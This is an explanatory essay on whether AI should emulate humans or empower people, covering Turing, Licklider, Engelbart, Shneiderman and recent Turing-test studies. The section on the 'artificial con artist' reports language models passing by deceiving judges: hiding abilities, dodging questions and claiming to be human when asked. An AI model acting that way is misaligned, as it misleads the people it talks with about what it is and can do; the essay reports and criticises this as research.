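# Emulating or empowering people: the debate over what AI should be designed to do

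## Where the distinction comes from and what the two goals mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Researchers have disagreed from the start about what such machines should be for. Some pursue the emulation goal, which is to build machines that reproduce human abilities and perform human tasks as well as people or better. Others pursue the empowerment goal, which is to build systems that increase what people can do while leaving them in control. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the most famous illustration of the emulation goal in 1950. The American researchers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart described an alternative in 1960 and 1962, respectively.

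The current wording comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who helped establish the study of human-computer interaction. In 2020 he called for a shift from emulating humans to empowering people. In 2022 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson applied the argument to wages and bargaining power. The question matters more in practice in late 2026 than it did for Turing or Licklider, because systems that learned from human writing now hold conversations that people mistake for human ones.

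Each label covers several aims. Someone can want a machine to reason as people do without wanting it to replace anyone. A tool can make its users faster but give them less say over the result. Arguments about the two goals often treat these different aims as the same.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question of whether machines can think, found it too vague to answer, and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. "Turing test" now usually refers to a simpler version developed by later researchers, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person, and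 the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Many accounts add a pass mark, requiring that the judge have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. But as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, those numbers come from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000 and are not part of the criterion.

Turing limited what the machine had to imitate. He kept the players out of the interrogator's sight and hearing, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play the game well. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, which he thought more promising than programming an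 adult mind directly, and he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Critics have disputed the test ever since, both as a measure of intelligence and as a goal for researchers.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted computers to work with people rather than compete with them. A psychologist by training, he drew on his own experience. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to log what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting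 their figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he was choosing which problems to take on by how much clerical effort they required.

Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one, but he used it to suggest a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, retrieve documents and draw graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but would have "a clearly secondary status" in that work. Licklider wanted computers to help while a problem was still taking shape, and to work fast enough to keep up with thought. To show how slow existing practice was, he described a commander who formulates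 a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer and gets twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle has ended.

Licklider based this division on the differences between people and computers. People, he wrote, are "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels running in parallel, and they can change their plans as new information comes in. Computers are fast and exact but do only what someone has programmed in advance. Together, the two could achieve what neither could alone, which researchers now call complementarity. If computers were more like people, there would be less to gain from pairing them. Parts of this contrast are now out of date. Licklider observed that people give each other goals but give computers step-by-step courses, whereas people now give language models goals in ordinary sentences.

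Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two similar arrangements that were not partnerships. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an earlier writer, the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. In automation, a machine does a task that a person did before. Licklider saw that the people who remained in large automated systems were often "there more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

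Those who cite Licklider as a founder of the empowerment tradition tend to leave out his views on where AI was heading. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider took that to leave five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He therefore recommended symbiosis as the best arrangement for an interim of unknown length, and gave no reason why people should stay in charge once machines thought better than they did.

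### Engelbart's augmented person

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using computers in this way, but he focused on the person rather than the partnership. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. He counted both quicker understanding and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble as gains. A shorter definition common today is using a machine to let a person do a task better, or do something that was impossible before.

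The computer was only one part of Engelbart's scheme. He listed four kinds of aid by which a culture extends what people can do: artifacts, language, methods and training. He wanted to improve the trained person and these aids as a single system, because changing one part alters what the others are good for. For example, he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with the sweep of a stylus. A writer who had one would type faster, but would also begin to write differently, putting down thoughts in any order and rearranging them afterwards. Engelbart first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim but later accepted it, on the understanding that the person and the aids together would become more intelligent, while the person's native intelligence would not rise.

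To show the effect of a worse tool, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. He reasoned that if this had been the only way to write, people would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations on paper and arrived at different concepts. The experiment demonstrated only the effect on handwriting. The rest was conjecture, but it shows why he expected better tools to change what people think about as well as how fast they think.

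Douglas Engelbart pictured an architect working at a screen three feet across with a computer called his "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, enters the thickness of the walls, looks at the building from the road above and moves the whole structure five feet. The clerk redraws, measures and looks things up. When the architect worries about glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

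In a later passage, Engelbart describes a fictional experienced user, Joe, who demonstrates a procedure for naming and defining a new concept. The computer asks a series of questions, choosing each one based on the last answer, and then produces the definition. Joe remarks that "it is actually the computer that is now in the executive seat". He sees no problem in this because he called up the procedure himself and can take the definition apart afterwards. Engelbart's idea of augmentation therefore required the person to start the process for his own purpose and be able to examine the result, but not to direct every step.

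The two founding texts also differ over what the machine is to its user. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. Engelbart also gave his machine a human title, "clerk", but it behaves like very good equipment. Sixty years later, Shneiderman argued firmly that the machine should be equipment.

### Shneiderman's two papers of 2020

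Shneiderman had held this position since at least 1997, when he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab several times. Maes was promoting software agents that act unprompted, using information about a user's interests. Shneiderman argued for designs that users could understand and control, as he recalled in *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

He published two papers in 2020 that readers often treat as one argument. *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals* divided AI research into two goals. Emulation meant understanding human abilities to build systems that match or surpass them. Application meant using AI methods to build widely used products and services. He thought both were worth pursuing. He objected only when the assumptions behind one goal drove work on the other, as when a team that wants to sell a household product begins by picturing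 a humanoid robot. He described four such mismatches.

| Picture that comes from emulation | Alternative for application |
|---|---|
| Intelligent agent: a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction | Powerful tool |
| Simulated teammate | Teleoperated device: a machine that a person steers from a distance |
| Autonomous system | Supervisory control: people set goals, watch and intervene while machines carry out the steps |
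| Humanoid robot | Mechanoid appliance: a machine whose shape follows from its job, such as a dishwasher |

The other paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (Shneiderman, 2020), appeared that September. Its first idea is a framework that treats human control and automation as separate dimensions, so that a design can have a great deal of both. The second is "a shift from emulating humans to empowering people". Here Shneiderman urges designers to change their language, images and metaphors so that they portray machines as tool-like appliances and teleoperated devices instead of intelligent autonomous teammates. The third is a governance scheme for companies and industries.

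*Three Fresh Ideas* replaced application with empowerment as the alternative to emulation. Empowerment is a narrower goal, because a company can build a widely used and profitable service, such as an automated telephone line that keeps callers away from staff, without empowering any of the people who have to use it. The paper also asked designers to move from emulation to empowerment, whereas *Design Lessons* had treated emulation and application as legitimate aims and asked researchers to keep them from distorting each other. To defend the claim in *Design Lessons*, Shneiderman has to produce examples of products that came out worse because their designers borrowed an assumption from emulation research. To defend the broader claim in *Three Fresh Ideas*, he has to give a reason to prefer empowerment as a general direction for design, even where imitation works.

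In his later writing, Shneiderman moves between the milder and stronger forms of the argument. His 2021 essay ran under a line urging computer scientists to enhance and empower humans, not replace them. In it he granted that both views of design have value, but called a vision that starts from machine autonomy dangerous for people, societies and the environment. A year later, in a summary page also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) returned to the milder form. He renamed the goals "AI science" and "AI engineering", called both valuable, and said that designers go astray when they apply lessons from the science to the engineering. He wrote that the wish to build human-like machines should be balanced by a recognition that many users want to be in control. He also disliked being seen as an opponent. When the *New York Times* profiled his views in May 2020,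 he told the University of Maryland that the article had cast him as a critic of AI, when he was really an advocate of human-computer interaction and visualization.

Working designers took this as a fairly simple instruction to begin from people's needs. In *Exercises in Human-Centered AI*, Wallach, Flohr and colleagues interpret it as a reversal of the usual talk of a "human in the loop". The designer puts the algorithm into a loop around people rather than fitting people in around an algorithm.

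### What "imitating human intelligence" can mean

At least five different aims go by this name.

A researcher may want to copy how people think, so that the program serves as a theory of the mind. Humanlike mistakes then count as evidence of success. Licklider mentioned a geometry program of the 1950s that proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Someone who just wanted theorems would have tried to get rid of the errors that a psychologist would have welcomed.

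A second aim is to match what people can do, whether or not the machine reasons or behaves as a person does. Full success is usually called human-level AI. Turing had this part of the emulation goal in mind when he wrote about machines competing with people.

Making machines that look or talk like people is a separate matter, and human-like AI is the better name for the result. An experiment with the Turing test shows that a machine's resemblance to people can be a poor guide to its ability. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real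 human in 73% of games. Without the character, the same model won 36%. GPT-4o, which also had no character to play, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple hand-written rules.

GPT-4o is clearly more capable than ELIZA, and the instructions given to GPT-4.5 did not make it more capable. Interrogators judged mostly by phrasing and the feel of the conversation, and seldom by knowledge or reasoning. Some decided a witness was human because it did not know something a machine would have known, so a model is more likely to be judged human if it hides some of what it can do.

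Results also vary with the set-up. When *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for a person. That study used GPT-4, an older model than the one that won 73%, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole difference. A language model has since passed in Finnish, which *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) presents as an especially demanding language and culture for the test.

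The fourth aim is automation, or taking over people's tasks. Jones and Bergen connect it with resemblance when they describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That connection holds for jobs that consist of conversation. In most other work, the customer does not care whether the machine seems human. Dishwashers, for example, replaced a great deal of human labour without resembling people.

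Finally, a system can learn from records of what people have said and done. Language models get most of their abilities this way, by learning to predict text that people wrote. This is a way to build a system, and it does not determine what the system is for. Dictation software learns from recordings of human speech but is used as a tool, while ELIZA slightly resembled a person without any such training. Turing's child machine was to learn instead from a teacher's rewards, punishments and instructions.

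The emulation goal combines two of these five aims, matching people's abilities and performing their tasks. An argument against one aim is not an argument against the others. For instance, the view that chatbots should not pretend to have feelings gives no reason to oppose training on human text or building a machine that can do a radiologist's job.

### What "empowering people" can mean

Shneiderman uses "empowering" to cover amplified abilities, control, creativity, clear responsibility and self-efficacy, which is psychologists' term for a person's belief that they can succeed at something. When judging a system, it helps to separate four kinds of power that a person might gain from it.

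One kind of power is ability, meaning what a person can get done with the system at hand. This was Engelbart's main concern. Another is control, which depends on whether the person decides what happens, can foresee what the machine will do, and can stop it or undo the result. A third is skill, meaning what the person can still do without the machine. Engelbart included training among his means of augmentation, but he meant training in the use of the aids, and someone can become expert with an aid while remaining unable to do the work without it. The last is bargaining power, which is what a person can obtain from an employer, a customer or a government because they need that person's work or consent. Economists have this kind in mind when they distinguish augmentation from automation.

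A technology often affects people's abilities, freedom of choice, skills and bargaining power in different ways. Satellite navigation helps a driver reach an unfamiliar address and leaves the driver free to ignore its directions, but it does little for the driver's skill at finding the way. If a hospital buys software that lets a junior nurse do part of a specialist's work, the nurse's ability rises and the specialist's bargaining power may fall, so whether the software empowers people depends on which people are meant.

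An example in Shneiderman's Issues in Science and Technology essay illustrates a choice between ability and control. He imagines an older person after dinner. Conventional AI might send a robot to clear the table and load the dishwasher, which he regards as an erosion of human agency. He would instead build a small dishwasher into or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in without waiting for a machine. Both designs get the plates clean, and his preference is easy to share if the person can lift a plate. Someone whose hands no longer grip would get more from the robot. Self-efficacy does not settle the choice between ability and control, because it is a belief, and people can feel capable without having gained either.

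The empowerment goal, as defined at the outset, requires two of the four: that the person can do more and that they stay in control. A system can meet that standard and still leave a worker without the skill or bargaining power they need.

### Why the two goals are not opposites

Five familiar technologies do not fit on a single line from emulation to empowerment, although Shneiderman's phrase about a shift *from* one goal *to* the other suggests such a line. In the grid below, imitation means looking or talking like a person, and the columns show whether the person concerned ends up more able and still in control.

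| | Person more able and in control | Person less able or less in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Voice assistant for a blind user | Chatbot that writes a student's essay |
| **Not human-like** | Phone camera; da Vinci surgical robot | MCAS flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX |

Every box contains an example, so a design's human likeness does not by itself determine whether it empowers people or takes something away from them. But five chosen examples cannot rule out a tendency. Shneiderman could accept every entry and still hold that teams who set out to imitate people build machines that users cannot predict more often than other teams do. Testing that claim would require a count of real projects.

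The rows also depend on what "imitation" means. If it means that a machine takes over a task people used to do, the phone camera and MCAS both move up, and only the da Vinci robot stays where it is.

Shneiderman's favourite example is the phone camera. Software sets the focus and exposure and often merges several frames into one picture, while the user picks the subject and the moment. The Next Web (2022) quotes him on phone cameras as proof that designers can automate some tasks heavily and still leave creative choices to people. The example is fair, though the owner of a good phone can take excellent pictures for years without learning anything about exposure.

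With the da Vinci system, a surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and instruments inside the patient follow the movements on a smaller scale, with the tremor filtered out. The system transmits the surgeon's skill and has none of its own, and the instruments stop if the surgeon lets go, although in a literal sense no machine in the grid imitates a person more closely. Its column is harder to settle than its row because the surgeon is more able and in control, while the patient, who is unconscious, gains only if the operation goes better.

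Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly while the pilots struggled to pull the nose back up. The word "augmentation" in a system's name therefore guarantees little. Shneiderman counts both crashes among the results of putting autonomy first. They are poor evidence against imitation, since Boeing didn't design MCAS to resemble a pilot, and many engineers would not call it AI. MCAS belongs in the right-hand column only because of what happened when the sensor failed, since most crews would never have noticed it with a working sensor.

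A voice assistant makes a blind person more able to act alone, for example by checking a train time or reading a letter aloud without a sighted helper. It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from human likeness. Many experienced users of screen readers set a flat synthetic voice to run far faster than anyone talks, which suggests that the benefit comes from speech itself and that a warm, natural manner is optional. Licklider's interest in speech was also practical, because he thought a military commander would not take time off to learn typing. The assistant does less to give users control, since someone who cannot see a medicine bottle cannot easily check what the assistant says is on the label.

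The essay-writing chatbot is the hardest case to place. It sits in the right column because teachers set essays so that students will be able to write and reason afterwards, and a student who has the chatbot write his essay skips that practice. It also seems to fit on the left, because in the short term the student keeps full control over the essay and may hand in better work than he could have written alone. An office manager who gets a routine letter from the same chatbot loses nothing she wanted to keep. The columns therefore sort uses rather than products, so one product can appear in both. If the student writes his own draft and asks the same chatbot which paragraph is weakest, that use belongs on the left.

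## Should AI research aim to imitate human intelligence?

In 1995 the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in an invited conference talk, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, that AI should give up Turing's goal. They admired Turing and agreed that his game had helped to start the field, but they objected to researchers still treating it as a target. As evidence that researchers still did, they quoted a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg, which defined AI as the enterprise of building a system that can "reliably pass the Turing Test".

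Their paper makes several independent arguments, some about the test as an experiment and others about what researchers neglect when they take people as the model. The evidence since 1995 supports some of these arguments and counts heavily against others.

### The test as an experiment

Hayes and Ford pointed out that the Turing test succeeds by finding no difference, a design that psychology students learn early to avoid. If a judge cannot tell the machine from the person, either the machine is as good as a person or the judge asked poor questions, and the result does not show which. They illustrated the problem with Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women used more colour words than men, saying "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this will look for it, so a good impostor has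 to know it too. Nobody knows how many such differences remain to be found, so the test has no fixed level of difficulty.

Anyone who claims that a machine has passed the test has to answer this objection. Jones and Bergen (2026) give two answers in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the experiment described earlier. The first is that they included ELIZA as a control, and interrogators usually picked the real person over it, so they were alert enough to catch a poor imitation. The second, stronger answer is that GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is not a null result, because interrogators did detect a difference between the model and the people but took it as a sign that the model was human. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same persona, won 65% of its games against online participants but 45% against students. Hayes and Ford distrusted results like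 the student figure, which may mean only that the students ran out of good questions.

The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human players was barely statistically significant. It was smaller than GPT-4.5's lead, but because both the model and the time limit had changed, it is unclear whether longer conversations help the judges.

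Other tests from 2026 are more exposed to the objection. In the Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context*, judges had no time limit, and some games lasted 100 minutes. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, with three undecided. This result is more striking because the researchers had expected the model to fail. But they counted any result that did not differ significantly from chance as a pass, which makes a smaller study easier to pass, and they did not include a weak program as a control. With only 36 games, the results are also compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three.

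*Who are you?* acknowledges the same weakness. It tested a system built from ten years of private messages to imitate one of the paper's authors. That author's friends and colleagues tried to tell the two apart and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from guessing. Speech is still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that talk aloud, human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly.

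Hayes and Ford also complained that the test cannot measure partial progress. A man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would lose almost every time, so a program could improve a great deal and still score nothing. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, made the same point and added that the test gives no hint of how to do better. Taken literally, their claim about partial progress was wrong, because a win rate over hundreds of games is a graded score, and it distinguishes ELIZA from LLaMa-3.1 and LLaMa-3.1 from GPT-4.5.

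This score does not reflect ability, as GPT-4o's near-tie with ELIZA showed. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how well a witness fits people's expectations of a human. That is useful to anyone worried about fraud, but it is a poor guide to whether a laboratory's new model is more intelligent than its last.

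### The artificial con artist

Hayes and Ford concluded that researchers who tried to build a machine that could win the imitation game would end up making "an artificial con artist". A player has to think constantly about the impression he is making. For a machine, they wrote, this means concealing any inhuman talent, lying about what it is, and persuading the judge that the human player is the machine. They had seen this at the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s, where one winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist.

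They also noticed that the game is unfair to people. One of the two players must be judged the machine, so if both were human, one would still fail. Some judges in the Loebner competition mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs of information.

The language models that passed did so by similar means. The Finnish researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for the part. The instructions were to seem ordinary and credible rather than intelligent or helpful. Under them, the model could forget details and dodge questions, but it was not to understand things too quickly, and it was to say it was human if anyone asked. The instructions also included using everyday expressions, which were very effective. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and the judge was right in only two. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem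 More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models" and adds that they seem to be very good at it.

Bernardo Gonçalves, a scholar of Turing's work, thinks this criticism is misdirected. His paper *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces the trickery to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Weizenbaum published an article in 1962 on how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and in 1966 he described his experiment with ELIZA as a striking form of Turing's test. The Loebner contests then rewarded programs like ELIZA. Turing wanted a machine that had learned to use language and made mistakes naturally as a result of learning. In a 1951 lecture, he said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating".

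Gonçalves adds that Turing had been content to use chess as the first test of machine intelligence. Turing's critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi insisted on language, because chess had fixed rules and did not impress them. On this reading, the imitation game was a thought experiment that responded to these critics by using language, as they had insisted. If so, Hayes and Ford misread it when they treated its changing rules as bad experimental design.

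This defence is only partly convincing, because Turing's paper contains more trickery than Gonçalves allows. In *Turing Test*, a review of the test's first fifty years, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman point to Turing's suggestion that a machine should pause for about 30 seconds over a sum and sometimes get it wrong, so that its speed and accuracy do not give it away. They regard the whole game as "inherently about deception".

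Gonçalves also accepts that language models have passed Turing's test, which fits poorly with his reading of it. He holds that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it to win. GPT-4.5 won most of its games only when researchers had instructed it to play a character. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with none would admit to being an AI. Their reply is reasonable, but in making it they concede Hayes and Ford's point, because the instructions the model needed were advice on how to deceive.

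Turing's intentions matter less here than what later researchers did with his game. Whitby also thought that Turing meant the game to change people's attitudes, not to define intelligence, but he still believed that the misreading had done damage. The con-artist objection is therefore a reason not to make passing the test an aim of research, but it doesn't apply to trying to build a machine that matches human abilities without posing as human.

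### Did the goal hold back useful work?

Hayes and Ford made a more serious accusation, that the wish to imitate people had led AI researchers to disown their own successes. Their main example was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. They thought expert systems had done very well. Yet academics and customers called them a failure because they were "brittle", meaning they worked only on the problems they were built for, though nobody holds that against other machines. Hayes and Ford looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants", one to mow the lawn and another to prepare their taxes. They also listed cameras, photocopiers and battery chargers that used AI methods without anyone calling them AI. In 1994, a writer in *The Atlantic* had dismissed traditional AI as a backwater, partly because no program could hold a convincing conversation.

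Whitby made the same complaint, writing that by imitating people the field was building "intellectual statues" when it needed "intellectual tools". A good product might resemble a workbench that helps a person get much more done, or it might run unseen. Hayes and Ford compared the tools they had in mind to hydraulic machinery, which amplifies muscle, and later called them cognitive orthoses. More than twenty years on, Shneiderman (2019) was still arguing that the dream of human-looking, independent machines had distracted many researchers from systems that enhance human capabilities.

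The evidence that the goal of imitating human intelligence did harm is thin. Critics have good reason to call expert systems brittle regardless of Turing, because an expert system may answer a question outside its field as firmly as one inside it, whereas anyone can see what a lawn mower can't do. None of the critics counted the researchers or the money that imitation had diverted. Whitby admitted that few people in the field would defend work on the imitation game if asked directly, and he placed its influence at a "subconscious or subcultural level", where it is hard to check. Gonçalves reports that the field's founders never planned to run the test. One of them, Marvin Minsky, publicly urged Loebner in 1995 to revoke his "stupid prize".

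A better case against imitation comes from the big projects that tried to copy human thought. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) names several of them. The General Problem Solver of 1961 was meant to simulate human thinking, Cyc to reproduce common sense, and Soar to reproduce at least some parts of human intelligence. They were among the most visible and best-funded projects in the history of AI, but none of them produced a machine with general intelligence. However, these projects were trying to copy how people reason, not to deceive a judge, so their record provides little evidence about a system that copies what people produce without having to produce it the same way.

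Hayes and Ford also asked why anyone would want a machine with human intelligence when there is "no shortage of humans" and people already know how to make more, a point Dietrich and colleagues repeat. The joke fails as economics because plenty of intelligence in the world doesn't guarantee a cardiologist in a particular town at three in the morning. Hayes and Ford insisted that even high-quality human cognition was in good supply, but what specialists charge suggests otherwise. A trained program can be copied in minutes, while replacing a trained specialist takes thirty years. Such copies would plainly be useful, though whether workers gain when they become cheap is a separate question.

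### Copying the mind in order to understand it

Whitby assumes an engineer's purpose in contrasting statues with tools. A student of anatomy has good reason to want a statue, and many cognitive scientists want models of the mind for their own sake. Brenden Lake and colleagues made the best-known recent case for such models in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), and argued that engineers would benefit too. People can learn a new kind of object or written character from a single example, but the neural networks of the time needed far more. One network that played Atari video games had practised each game for over 900 hours, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two. Lake and colleagues proposed giving machines some of what young children seem to have, including a rough grasp of physics, an understanding that other people have goals, and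 a habit of building new ideas out of old parts.

Language models have since closed some of this gap without those ingredients. A trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. But training it takes thousands of times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so Lake and colleagues' puzzle about how children learn from so little remains unsolved.

Hayes and Ford thought that even psychologists should not try to build a replica of a person. They wanted a general science of cognition, in which a machine with the abilities of a dog would count as an interesting result. Dietrich and colleagues go further and say that the scientific argument for replicas "gets the flow of information backwards", because researchers would have to understand how a mind works before they could build one to study.

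Language models have weakened half of this reply, because their developers produced very broad abilities without first understanding how people have them. The other half still looks right, because a system can talk like a person and be a poor model of one. *Who are you?* cites a set of 19 experiments by Peng and colleagues, who gave language models more than 500 answers from each of many people and asked the models to respond as those people would. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the models' responses and the people's was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The models could match a population's responses overall and still predict each person's poorly.

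Dietrich and colleagues also object on moral grounds. A machine with a human-like psychology might suffer and fear death, and they consider curiosity an unacceptable reason for creating one. This objection applies to copying the whole mind, with its motives and feelings, but not necessarily to building a program that equals a person at translation or chess.

### What aircraft builders learned from birds

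Critics of imitation often compare AI with aviation, but the idea behind the comparison is older than AI. *On AI Anthropomorphism* quotes the American historian Lewis Mumford, who held that "the most ineffective kind of machine" is a realistic imitation of a person or another animal. Mumford saw designs based on living things as an obstacle inventors must overcome. The wheel illustrates his point, since no animal has one.

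Hayes and Ford compared imitating people in AI to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. In their account of flight, inventors tried for centuries to build birds. Some put a beak on the front in case it helped with stability, and a textbook on aircraft design included flapping wings as late as 1911. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal based the wings and tails of his gliders on those of birds. Progress came, they wrote, when the Wright brothers stopped imitating birds and worked on the problems one at a time: lift, the ratio of power to weight, balance from side to side, and control of pitch and yaw. Today's aircraft would fail a Turing test for flight because they cannot land on a branch, but this doesn't matter to passengers.

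Hayes and Ford's claim that nobody discovered the aerofoil in nature is too strong. Lilienthal measured the lift of curved surfaces modelled on birds' wings, and the Wrights started from his tables before they built a wind tunnel and made their own. Birds also showed that something heavier than air could fly, at a time when many people doubted that a machine would. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers then built gliders with wings that twisted, which let them control rolling from side to side.

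Builders of flying machines had to give up flapping. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, and a machine that tries to do both with one moving part is difficult to build at human size. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley drew an aircraft with a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. This separation let engineers improve each function alone and measure the improvement. They then learned from aerodynamics which features of a bird mattered. Whitby stresses that people came to understand bird flight through aerodynamics, not the other way round.

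Copying an animal seems to help until people can define their goal without referring to the animal and measure whether they have reached it. Hayes and Ford partly agreed, conceding that it "made good sense" to copy birds while nobody knew how flight worked. The question is whether the study of thinking has reached the stage that the study of flight had reached by 1903.

In some fields, a program can check results, such as a proof or a game of chess, without consulting anyone. But no general theory of thinking compares with aerodynamics, which lets engineers judge an aircraft without reference to birds. Whitby wanted a definition of intelligence that referred to neither humans nor machines, and he admitted that researchers had made only tentative attempts at one. Much of what people want from AI has to be judged by human standards. A translation is good if readers find it faithful and clear,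 and whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person asking meant.

Inventors who studied birds could see their shape and movements but not the small adjustments that kept them in the air. AI researchers have more to copy, because people have written down an enormous number of questions together with their answers, arguments, corrections and working. This gives imitation an advantage that Hayes and Ford did not consider.

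Those who want to imitate people sometimes argue that every human ability proves a physical system can have that ability, just as birds proved that flight was possible. This is a good reason to keep trying after a failure, but it does not show that copying is the way to succeed. Human ability need not be the limit either, since aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird.

### How language models learn from people

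Hayes and Ford described a Turing test for flight, which a machine would pass only if nobody could tell it from a bird by watching it fly, whatever its internal workings. They thought this was a hopeless goal for engineers. But developers of language models have done something very similar with human writing.

Training starts with a huge collection of text and a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are random at first. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then looks up the token that the human author wrote and calculates a penalty:

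penalty = −log(probability that the network gave to the author's token)

If the network gave the author's token a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2, using natural logarithms. At 0.6 the penalty is about 0.5, and at 1 it is zero. The program changes each of the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then moves on to the next piece of text, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

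This is imitation in a strict sense, because the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people continue such passages in each way. The network therefore learns human errors along with human knowledge, since predicting a mistaken belief lowers the penalty when most writers repeat it.

Training a network to predict human writing teaches it more than style, because what people write depends on what they are writing about. A network that can add will predict the last line of a sum better than one that has only learned what sums look like. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist who writes that a solution turned blue has seen it happen, but the network has to infer the colour from the description of the experiment.

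Gonçalves considers the result a scientific discovery because it showed that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. It also contradicted Whitby's prediction that no machine would ever pass the Turing test, partly because nobody would have a use for one that could. Whitby was especially cynical about the idea that the ability might simply emerge in computers with enough memory and performance. It did emerge in much that way, with the addition of human text, in models that companies were building for other purposes.

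A model at this stage continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on good answers that people have written, which is still imitation. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and they train the model to produce the kind people prefer. This comparison training rewards answers that people approve of, even if they don't match anything a person wrote.

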